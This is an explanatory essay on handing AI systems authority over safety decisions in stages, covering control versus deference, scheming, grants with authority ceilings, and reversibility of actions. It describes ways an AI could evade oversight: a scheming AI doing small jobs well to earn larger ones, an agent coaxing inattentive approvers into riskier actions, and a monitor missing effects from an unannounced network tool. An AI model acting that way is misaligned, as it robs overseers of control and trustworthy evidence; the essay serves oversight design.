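# Staged, scoped and revocable deference to AI on alignment and safety decisions

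## What it means to defer to an AI on a safety decision

Companies that build advanced AI systems repeatedly have to decide whether a system is safe enough to keep training, to use inside the company, or to release to the public. People base these decisions on tests, research and argument, and AI systems now do a good deal of the testing and research. Staged deference is a proposal to let AI systems settle some of these questions themselves, a few at a time. Developers would start with narrow questions and questions where people can undo a mistake, then move to larger ones if those go well. They would write down in advance what would lead them to extend their trust or withdraw it. Most of the work involved is alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend.

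To defer to an AI is to act on its judgment without independently checking it. A patient defers to a doctor in the same way when they take a prescribed drug without reading the clinical trials.

### Labour, advice and deference

A hypothetical developer's safety tests produce 500 anomalies a month. An anomaly is a test run in which the model did something the testers did not expect, such as stopping halfway through a task or editing a file it had no reason to touch. Most anomalies have ordinary explanations, such as a broken test, but a few may be the first sign of something dangerous. Somebody has to decide whether to investigate each one or close the case.

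The developer can use an AI for labour in this decision. The AI collects the logs, reruns the test and puts the results in a file, and a staff member reads the file and decides. If the developer also wants advice, the AI adds a recommendation with reasons, which the staff member weighs against the file before deciding. Under deference, the developer closes a case once the AI marks it harmless, without anyone opening the file.

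Whether a person is taking advice from an AI or deferring to it depends on what the person does, whatever the procedure calls it. A reviewer with four hours to get through 500 recommendations has just under half a minute for each and will mostly be approving the AI's verdicts, though the company may still call this human review. Delegating labour to an AI can also become deference. If the AI chooses which logs go into the file, the person deciding sees only what the AI selected, and has deferred to it on what is relevant.

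The scope of a deference arrangement is the set of decisions it covers. It can be as narrow as closing anomalies from one group of tests or as wide as deciding what the safety team studies next year. The arrangement's stage is its place in a planned sequence in which the scope grows or people check less of the AI's work. At an early stage, a person might approve every closure beforehand, so the AI is still only advising. At a later stage, the AI might close cases itself while people audit one in twenty afterwards.

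Revocability is the practical ability to withdraw deference, which takes more than an off switch. The developer must be able to stop the AI, know when to do so, and have something to put in its place. With the anomalies, stopping the AI is easy. Knowing when to stop it is harder, because a wrongly closed case looks exactly like a rightly closed one until somebody reopens it. Replacing the AI requires people who can still read 500 files a month, and the team may not have them after two years of leaving the job to the AI.

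### From distrust to full deference

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a range from control to full deference. Under control, developers treat an AI as "maximally untrusted". They assume it is working against them as cleverly as it can, and arrange its work so that it still could not cause a catastrophe. Under full deference, the developer relies on the AI for everything, including safety research and strategy, and no control remains, so a badly misaligned AI would mean serious trouble. Greenblatt usually means full deference when he writes "deferring" without qualification.

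Both conditions come in degrees, so deference can be partial. A developer could keep only enough control to guard against some kinds of misalignment, though not the worst, and defer in a few areas that are hard to check while people do the work in the others. It could also defer completely on some tasks and keep control, or withhold full trust, on the rest. In either case, people still decide or check whatever they have not handed over.

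Greenblatt writes mainly about full deference and spends only a few sentences on this middle ground, but he expects task-by-task deference to matter "well before full deference". His reasons have to be inferred from the rest of his argument. As AI systems improve, a developer that insists on checking everything falls further behind those that don't, so the pressure to defer gradually extends to more decisions. An AI may also become trustworthy on some matters before others. If people could safely defer to it on everything except strategy, they could keep making strategic decisions themselves until a later system was fit to make them. Greenblatt thinks AI systems will eventually become so capable that control stops working, and people will then have to either trust them or not use them.

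Greenblatt says that rushing into full deference carries huge risks and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. If rushed deference has to happen, he would defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be deceptive. He also hopes that these first AIs would make their successors more trustworthy.

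### Two plans for handing over research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith aims for something short of full deference, namely AI labour that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He distinguishes it from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. A developer could reach an alignment MVP without hand-off. For example, AIs might do research at full speed while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. Whether that counts as deference depends on whether people can find the problems.

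Carlsmith therefore sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether a number, such as a benchmark score, went up. In what he calls normal science, researchers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. Conceptual research can't be checked by experiment or proof, so people can judge it only by thinking about it, as they do with philosophy or long-range forecasting, where they have a poor record of reaching agreement. Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith would automate that part first. The developer could then use a great deal of AI labour to test and improve the methods for judging the conceptual part. He thinks the plan has "a real shot" but could plausibly fail because people cannot evaluate the research, the AIs sabotage it, or nobody puts in enough time, money and staff.

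Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, proposed a plan in 2025 that goes as far as hand-off. People would build AI agents somewhat more capable than themselves. Once people were satisfied that the agents were not faking good behaviour, looked competent and safe, and would probably stay that way without human oversight, the agents would take over and build and vet their own successors. People could not control the last generation of agents, but they would trust it because each generation had good grounds for trusting the next.

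The steps in Carlsmith's plan go from one kind of work to another, starting with the kind that is easiest to check. In Clymer's plan, they go from one generation of AI to the next, and people make a single very large judgment near the beginning. Deference that widens in scope by stages is closer to Carlsmith's plan, though any developer that replaces its models every few months will also face Clymer's question.

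### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and scheming

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, based a more detailed sketch on plans like these. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to align Agent N+1 and ultimately produce an overall safety assessment, which they define as a calibrated estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2.

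Under one definition, an AI is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Some authors use the word only for an AI that behaves well in training to gain power later. The broader definition still excludes isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the work.

The sketch has two stages. In the early stage, agents carry out fairly open-ended research tasks. They optimise against measures of alignment, build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models for bad behaviour. People set the targets and research directions, and assemble the safety assessment. In the late stage, the agents come up with new measures and new lines of research. They also increasingly assemble the safety assessment, using concepts that become less and less familiar to human readers. People evaluate the results,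 steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

Between the stages, humans mainly hand over one kind of task to AI, the hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but anyone can check the answer. The worrying fuzzy tasks are the hard-to-supervise ones, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these because nobody can safely measure the thing that matters, which is what a powerful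 system would do once it could cause serious harm. Researchers instead measure stand-ins and then argue about what the stand-ins show.

In the early stage, people do most of the fuzzy work that the conclusion rests on, but this work is hard to separate cleanly from the crisp work left to the AI. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated red teaming, in which an AI probes another for bad behaviour, looks crisp but contains many small judgment calls about which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to read a given transcript. Sorting the 500 anomalies into harmless and suspicious also takes judgment, because the difficulty lies in defining "suspicious".

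### How far the practice has gone

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case, and nearly all the published figures concern labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish report on the company's share prospectus. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* puts Google's share at 75% in April 2026 and adds that engineers have to approve the code.

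That condition matters because, if engineers really check what they approve, the AI is only supplying labour. But the prospectus, as Europa Press reports it, also puts the daily volume of code per Anthropic engineer in the third quarter of 2026 at more than 45 times the 2024 average. Anthropic cautions that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, but they are a fair measure of how much there is to read, and no engineer reads 45 times as fast as two years ago. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic found in retrospect that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

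In research, the division still resembles the early stage of the British sketch. In one project Anthropic describes, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had already turned a vague question into a precise one by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

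Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the work measured was fully autonomous. Claude studied how staff and AI carried out a sample of some 15,000 tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Those ratings require judgment because the extent to which an AI has taken over a piece of research is hard to define, so the most quoted figure on the subject is partly an AI's judgment.

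The same report may contain the clearest sign of deference on a safety matter. Every week a monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of what Anthropic's AI agents have done, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. For the rest, the company has made a standing decision to rely on the system's ranking of what is worrying. This is the anomaly example at a much larger scale, and it may well be the sensible way to use scarce human attention.

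METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weak guide to less clearly defined work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

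No developer in these accounts has let an AI decide whether a new model is safe. In a passage Europa Press quotes, Anthropic told investors that it does not expect to be able to let Claude design and build successive generations safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

### Why go by steps, and why steps might mislead

Deferring to an AI in steps limits the damage from its mistakes. If a developer defers only on closing anomalies from one group of tests, a mistake will usually mean one missed investigation, whereas a mistake in the whole safety assessment could lead the developer to deploy a dangerous system. Deferring in steps also produces evidence about the AI's judgment. After six months, for example, the AI might have sorted 3,000 anomalies, and people can recheck a sample to learn which kinds of case it handles badly. A developer that had to choose between full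 deference and none would have to decide before it had this evidence.

An AI's record of sorting anomalies is weaker evidence than it looks. If two of the 500 anomalies in a month are dangerous, an AI that closed every case without looking would be right 99.6% of the time. Even a record that showed skill at sorting anomalies would not show that the AI can make the later decisions well, such as what to study or whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Those decisions are fuzzier, and people are worse at telling when someone has made them badly. A scheming AI would also have good reason to do the small jobs well if that led people to give it the large ones.

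Greenblatt disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much of this doubt would remain if scheming were ruled out. He accepts that real deference will happen under conditions enormously different from those of any test. But his strategy assumes that once developers have ruled out scheming, tampering and a few other causes of misleading results, ordinary differences between test and practice probably won't make careful tests badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues think that honest agents could cause the same problem. Agents trained on human approval learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss, and several pieces of evidence may share the same mistake. A later experiment would expose the error in most sciences, but in alignment it may not be exposed until the misaligned system is deployed.

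## Writing down what the AI may decide

A grant is a written record of what an AI may decide, how closely people supervise it, how long the arrangement lasts and on what conditions. A developer can use one to guard against the AI gradually gaining authority that nobody decided to give it. This happens, for example, when a reviewer checks every closed case in March, half of them in May and none in July. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists a similar failure, in which authority comes from default settings or broad consent and users never had real control over it.

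### From flagging a result to releasing a model

"Trusting the AI with safety work" could mean handing over any of several decisions, so a developer has to know which decisions it makes before it can hand any over. In a safety programme, they come roughly in this order. Staff flag an odd test result and decide whether to investigate it or close the case. They choose the next experiment, decide when to stop it and judge what the result shows. They then select and weigh the evidence for the safety assessment. Finally, they recommend that the company train a successor or release the model it has.

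*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes tasks by eleven characteristics: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task needs) and subjectivity. Three matter most here. Criticality is how important the task is and how bad failure would be. Verifiability is how difficult and costly it is to check the outcome. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects.

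Flagging an odd result does well on all three criteria, since a false alarm wastes an hour and any colleague can check the log. Recommending a release does badly on all three. The decisions in between are harder to classify. A team that chooses a poor experiment can run a different one next month, but it may never learn that the first choice was poor. A judgment about what an experiment shows is even harder to check, and other people start building on it straight away.

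Tomašev and colleagues tie an agent's permissions to the characteristics of the task. An agent can hold a standing permission for routine tasks that are less critical and easy to reverse. For high-stakes tasks, it gets permission only when needed and only until the task ends, and a person may have to approve. The researchers also propose "contract-first decomposition", under which a delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the delegator splits the task into smaller pieces until it can verify each one with an available method, such as a software test or a formal proof.

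This approach works poorly for much alignment research. A developer could split the question of whether a model deceives its testers into many checkable pieces, such as whether a given answer contradicts a given log. But someone must still judge whether the pieces add up to a pattern of deception, and that judgment is about as hard to check as an answer to the original question. A developer that followed the rule strictly would leave that judgment to people.

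The framework also requires authority to narrow as agents pass it on. An agent that hands part of its job to another may give it access only to the resources that part needs. If the AI sorting anomalies asks a second AI to summarise a long log, the second AI can read that log but can't close the case. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent that is good at a task may still be bad at judging whether another agent can do it, so it may need separate permission to delegate. For long chains of delegation, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Nobody can usefully hold an AI liable for a bad safety decision, so a safety team would have to rely on the AI stopping to ask a person.

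### How much a person stays involved

These characteristics describe the task, but a grant also has to specify the human's role. Engineers have long used numbered scales for this. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role.

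For the 500 monthly anomalies, the person at level 1 is an operator who sorts the cases and occasionally asks the AI for help with a log. At level 2, the person is a collaborator who divides the cases with the AI. At level 3, the AI sorts all the cases and consults the person on the difficult ones. At level 4, the person is an approver whom the AI contacts only when it is stuck or about to take an action that needs a signature. At level 5, the person is an observer with an activity log to read and an emergency off-switch.

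A grant that gave only a level number would be ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the labels describe the AI's role. A "consultant" on that scale is an AI that does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy doesn't follow automatically from capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with access to a full computer may stop constantly for feedback. A better model is therefore not in itself a reason for a safety team to supervise less.

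Level 4 is the weak point of the scale. Feng and colleagues worry about meaningless rubber-stamping, and about a misaligned agent that gradually gets an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They also point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click. The scale also has no obvious place for audits. A team that lets the AI close cases and later reopens some of them does more than observe, but it approves nothing beforehand. A grant should therefore describe the supervision level in plain words, stating who reads which files and when.

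### A ceiling that good results cannot raise

If an AI does well, somebody will eventually propose giving it more authority. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how a grant can allow this and still keep a firm limit. The person issuing the grant fixes three things at the start. The ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the grant could ever permit. The initial authority is the part of B that is active on the first day. The "transition envelope" lists the kinds of change after which the grant remains valid, such as a revised plan.

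From then on, a monitor outside the AI's control works out the AI's active authority, P, with one rule:

P = P_proposed ∩ B

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets. Suppose B contains two effects: recommending that a case be closed, and closing it. On the first day, only recommending is active. If the system later proposes that the AI should recommend, close cases and edit the tests, the overlap contains only the first two, because editing the tests is not in B. Authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only within B and only when the kind of evidence named in the grant supports it. Only a new grant from a person can replace B.

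The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If the AI changes in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if every action the AI proposes lies inside B.

Zhang and Zhang use this set-up to prove a non-amplification theorem. However much the AI changes, none of its protected effects (the ones the monitor guards, such as changing the status of a case) falls outside a ceiling that a person issued. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

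- Every protected effect has to go through the monitor.
- The effects the monitor checks when the AI requests an action must include all the effects the action really has.
- All authority the AI holds or passes on must lie inside an issued ceiling.
- The AI must have no control over the monitor.

The proof is that, for any action a the monitor admits, Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B. That is, the action's actual effects lie within its requested effects, which lie within the active authority, which lies within the ceiling.

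The second assumption is easy to break by accident. In a longer version of the proof, Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that may run tests but has no network access. An update then adds a network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent runs a test whose output now goes to an outside server. The monitor treats this as an ordinary test and allows it, and would do so every time.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the kinds of effect an AI can have. It does not show whether the user would still accept the AI, whether an action serves the user's purpose, or whether several permitted effects cause harm together. For example, an AI can close a dangerous case within its scope without exceeding the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang have not yet measured how often such problems arise in real systems, and they offer no general method for choosing B.

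Test passes and low error rates often come from the same session that stands to gain from them. Their most useful result for a safety team is that if an AI can produce all the evidence it needs to rise, the only guarantee against a hostile AI is B itself, whatever level the AI currently occupies. So a developer should sign only a ceiling it could accept if the AI reached it on the first day. The developer can hold back the more dangerous parts of B by requiring something the AI can't produce, such as an independent evaluation or a person's signature. On this analysis, a promotion ladder whose last step removes all supervision has no ceiling.

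Zhang and Zhang also notice that the AI's active authority tends to rise towards B and stay there, because evidence accumulates and doesn't expire. They suggest dropping any permission the AI hasn't used for a while. This limits everyday exposure but doesn't change the worst case, because the AI can earn the permission back.

### Why a new model needs a new grant

In this model the holder of a grant is the AI model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Zhang and Zhang sort the changes that can make a grant stale into six overlapping classes:

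- a change to what steers the agent, such as a new model or new instructions
- new capabilities
- delegation to other agents
- a new phase of the task
- outside content that turns into lasting instructions
- a change to the monitoring itself

They don't demand a fresh grant after every model update. A grant could list some updates in its envelope and survive them.

There are good reasons to be stricter about safety decisions. The record that justified the grant covers the old model's mistakes. A successor may make fewer mistakes overall but make them on different cases, while the reviewers have learned to look for the old ones. Evidence that the old model wasn't scheming is only weak evidence about a new one that was trained differently. The successor is also often the model being tested, so if version 4 takes over version 3's grant, it may end up sorting anomalies from its own tests.

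Feng and colleagues make a similar proposal, which they call "autonomy certificates". A third party would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to apply again, though minor updates could go through faster. Reapplying is a burden for a company that replaces its models every few months. The company can reduce that burden by leaving the old version in place while the new one only makes recommendations.

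A grant should sometimes lapse even when the AI has not changed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing software to publishing it. The equivalent in a safety team is the two weeks before a release, when the AI reads the same sort of log as before, but closing a case may now remove the last chance to find a problem.

### A grant for sorting anomalies

Utah has already written down one kind of professional judgment that an AI may make. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) relaxes state regulation for 12 months so that an AI from the health company Doctronic can renew prescriptions. The agreement covers only the services specified in the company's written proposal. The Office's director can amend the proposal, but only in writing and after consulting the state's licensing division. Every month, the company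 reports how often physicians agreed with the AI's approvals and refusals.

Supervision loosens separately for each class of drug. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class, then about 10% at random. Progress has been slow, and after about three months a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to a status update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This AI would not be allowed to write a first prescription, however many renewals it handled well. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah approved that step in October 2026, in a separate pilot with another company and only for acne.

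Utah's experience also shows why a grant should name the people who can withdraw it. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending that the Doctronic pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state acknowledged in its reply that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). But the termination clause lets only the Office or the company end the agreement, at any time and for any reason. State law likewise lets the Office remove a participant at will (FindLaw, *§ 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*). The agreement gave the board, which had the clinical expertise, no power to order a suspension.

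The hypothetical developer with 500 anomalies a month could write its grant as follows.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anomalies from the coding tests and the tool-use tests, about 400 of the 500 a month. The AI may mark a case harmless or send it to a person. |
| Exclusions | The AI may not close a case if the tested model changed logs, permissions or monitoring software, if it contacted an outside network, if it is a version of the AI itself, or if a staff member has flagged the case. The AI may not edit tests, delete records or let another AI close cases. |
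| Supervision level | At the start, a person reads the file and approves every closure. |
| Ceiling | The AI closes cases within the scope by itself, and people reopen one closure in twenty, chosen at random. No record of good results can lower that rate, add other tests or give the AI a say in what to test. |
| Expiry | Six months after signature, unless the signatories issue a new grant. |
| Model version | One named version, with the instructions and tools on record at signature and no memory carried from case to case. The grant survives repairs to the log viewer. It lapses if the version, instructions or tools change, or when testing for a release begins. |
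| Widening | The head of safety testing and a reviewer from outside the team must both sign any step up to the ceiling. Anything beyond it needs a new grant. |
| Withdrawal | Anyone on the triage team may suspend the grant at once. Only the head of safety testing may restore it. |

At the ceiling, if the AI closes 360 of the 400 cases in scope, people read 158 files instead of 500: the 40 cases it sends on, the 100 outside the scope and 18 closures reopened for audit. Any single wrong closure has a one-in-twenty chance of being audited. The exclusions therefore protect better against rare and serious errors than the audit does.

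### Whether judgment has a boundary

File access has a clear limit, because an AI can either open a folder or it can't, but judgment doesn't seem to have one. An AI that may only recommend can still settle a question if everyone follows its recommendations, and an AI that closes minor cases shapes what the team believes about a model. A critic could fairly say that the table above limits the AI's formal authority but not its influence.

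An institution can define part of what an AI may decide by specifying which actions it may take. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term "delegation envelope" for the region of actions authorised in advance. The AI acts inside the envelope, asks at its edge and, outside it, either refers the matter to a person or does nothing. One of their examples is "draft but do not send". In another, an AI may rebook an employee's trip by itself only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare stays under a cap. Ordinary software can check all three conditions against the booking, regardless of how the AI reached its choice.

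The exclusions in the anomaly grant can also be checked, since the logs show whether a model contacted an outside network. An exclusion for "anything suspicious" could not be checked this way. Utah's rules for a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, contain both kinds of limit. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the AI may not renew benzodiazepines, and it must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality or signs of mania. Anyone can check the first limit against a list of drugs, but an AI that misreads a patient will cross the second without noticing, and probably without anyone else noticing either.

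Zhang and Zhang run into the same difficulty. Their monitor can check mechanically whether an effect lies within P, but to check whether an action still serves the authorised goal, it would need a "semantic oracle", a component that reliably judges what the action means. They leave building one as an open problem. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting the AI act if the probability that it meets every condition is high enough, with a higher threshold for more serious actions. This helps with honest uncertainty, but somebody has to estimate the probability. If the AI does it, the limit on the AI's judgment depends on that same judgment.

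A grant can better handle decisions that are minor individually but significant in total. Armesto and Kolb note that an institution may let someone draft payments and approve payments, yet forbid them to do both for the same payment. Closing one case in which a model stopped halfway through a task is a small decision, but closing 40 amounts to finding that the behaviour is harmless, which nobody authorised the AI to do. The developer can catch this by counting closed cases and sending the next one to a person once the AI has closed ten from the same test in a month.

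The AI's influence on people's decisions is the hardest part to contain. An AI needs no special access to write a few pages recommending a model's release, and those pages could influence the company more than a thousand closed cases would. Limits on the AI's actions do little to prevent this, so the grant must also restrict which decisions people may base on the AI's judgment. The anomaly grant also needs a term that bars anyone from citing closed cases as evidence that a model is safe unless people have rechecked a sample for that purpose.

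Such a rule is easier to break than a file permission, because no monitor can detect why an executive felt reassured. The objection is therefore fairly weak when the AI sorts anomalies, since each verdict has one recorded effect, and much stronger when it judges what the evidence shows, since the verdict takes effect by changing what people believe. For judgments about evidence, a developer can write down who may rely on the AI and for what, but it must count on its staff to comply.

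## Sorting decisions by whether they can be undone

The AI in the triage example may close a case but may not delete a record, because people can reopen a wrongly closed case but cannot recover a deleted record. Much of the appeal of staged deference comes from letting the AI make the decisions that people can undo while people make the rest. To apply this rule, a developer needs to know what undoing a decision involves, and many safety decisions are harder to undo than they look.

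### What it takes to undo a decision

A decision is reversible if people can undo its effects at acceptable cost after they notice an error. This depends on three quantities. The cost of reversal is the money, work and lost time it takes to get back to an acceptable state. The setting time is how long people have before the effects become permanent. The detection lag is the time between the wrong decision and someone noticing that it was wrong. Even if the cost is acceptable, people can undo the decision only if

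detection lag + time needed to undo < setting time

Suppose the developer keeps its raw logs for 90 days and needs one day to reopen a case. It then has 89 days to notice that a case was wrongly closed. If its auditors usually reach a case after four months, the developer usually can't use its right to reopen the case, because the logs are gone by then.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how AI agents can change course in the middle of a task, classes an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensation would take too many resources. It also distinguishes an agent's beliefs, which people can always roll back by cutting its working context, from its changes to the world, which they can only sometimes undo. For safety work, those changes include what people now think. Managers who have read an AI's mistaken verdict will still remember it after a developer removes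 it from the AI's context.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4. An R0 action changes nothing. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 action, it can reach an acceptable equivalent with known and limited effort. An R3 action takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair, and an R4 action is irreversible. Exact restoration is possible only if the agent has a full record of the earlier state and existing authority to restore it, and if no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An email to a journalist therefore stays in R4 even if the sender can delete it from the server.

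The experiments show that an undo command can restore an earlier state and still destroy later work. In one test, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared versions of the file kept the later edit, but it left the decision to a person when both edits touched the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added since, although the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Reversing an action takes more work or destroys more as other people build on the result.

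*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing an undo by its consequences. For example, reverting a file on one computer does not retract a release. The harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should have beforehand.

When choosing what to hand over, a developer has to ask how bad a mistake would be while it lasts, as well as whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. Some irreversible actions, such as deleting a duplicate screenshot, don't need anyone's approval.

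### Ten safety decisions

The table applies the three quantities to decisions at the hypothetical developer. Its entries are rough judgments about an ordinary case, and a real developer would have to make its own.

| Decision | Cost of reversal | Setting time | Detection lag | Who decides at an early stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag an odd result | Minutes | Long | Hours | AI |
| Close an anomaly case | Under an hour | Until the logs expire or a release goes ahead | Months, unless an audit picks the case | AI, with audits |
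| Choose an experiment | The price of running another | Weeks, or less if staff move to it | Often unlimited | AI for small experiments, people for new lines of research |
| Accept a reading of a result | Low, then rising | Until others build on it, often days | Months | A person, on the AI's advice |
| Drop a test | Low | Until the next release goes out without it | Often unlimited | People |
| Make a monitor less sensitive | Minutes to reset, but missed events stay missed | Immediate for those events | Long | People |
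| Delete logs | Impossible without a copy | Immediate, or when the backup expires | Until someone needs them | People |
| Train a successor | The computing bill and the lost months | Until others rely on its work | Months | People |
| Release a model on the company's own servers | High once customers depend on it | Hours for misuse, months for dependence | Days to months | People |
| Release a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) | Impossible | The first download | Makes no difference | People |

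Dropping a test is the least obvious decision to reserve for people. Anyone can restore the test in an afternoon, so a scheme that sorted decisions only by how hard they are to reverse would leave this one to the AI. But once nobody runs the test, no failure will prompt anyone to restore it. Deleting logs causes a related problem, because people then take longer to notice any bad decision they could have checked against those logs. Both decisions should stay with people, even though neither seems important at the time.

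People may not apply this kind of caution instinctively. In a study of students using a general-purpose agent, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that high stakes alone did not make participants withdraw trust and ask for confirmation. They did so on a task that was harder to reverse and visible to outsiders, but the tasks differed in several other ways, so the study can't establish which feature mattered. If safety staff react similarly, they will insist on approving a public release but pay little attention when a test is dropped, because outsiders don't see it.

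Sorting the decisions also takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi report that one of them reviewed a sample of the draft labels in their five-class scheme with an AI's help. Of the 148 resulting ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the action in a less reversible class and six put it in a more reversible one. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who would see the action and who could repair it. People should do the labelling, because a developer that let its AI label the AI's decisions would be deferring to it on how closely to supervise it. They can treat a decision as irreversible until they know how to classify it, which is the scheme's default for unrecognised actions.

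### How often agents do things they cannot undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on the company's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way.

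Claude assigned all these labels, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data for privacy reasons. When they checked the method, they found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. The share also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and almost half of it was software engineering, where old versions of a file are usually easy to recover.

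Even at face value, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If each call an agent makes has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls has a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so the 55% figure would be lower for most tasks and higher for a few.

The tools themselves allow much more. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use and classed 115 of them, or 21%, as irreversible. That is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. They counted available tools, not how often agents use them, so their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Together, the two figures suggest that agents mostly do harmless things with tools that would let them do harm. A safety team should therefore base its exclusions on what the AI's tools can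 do, because the record so far may only reflect the jobs people have given it.

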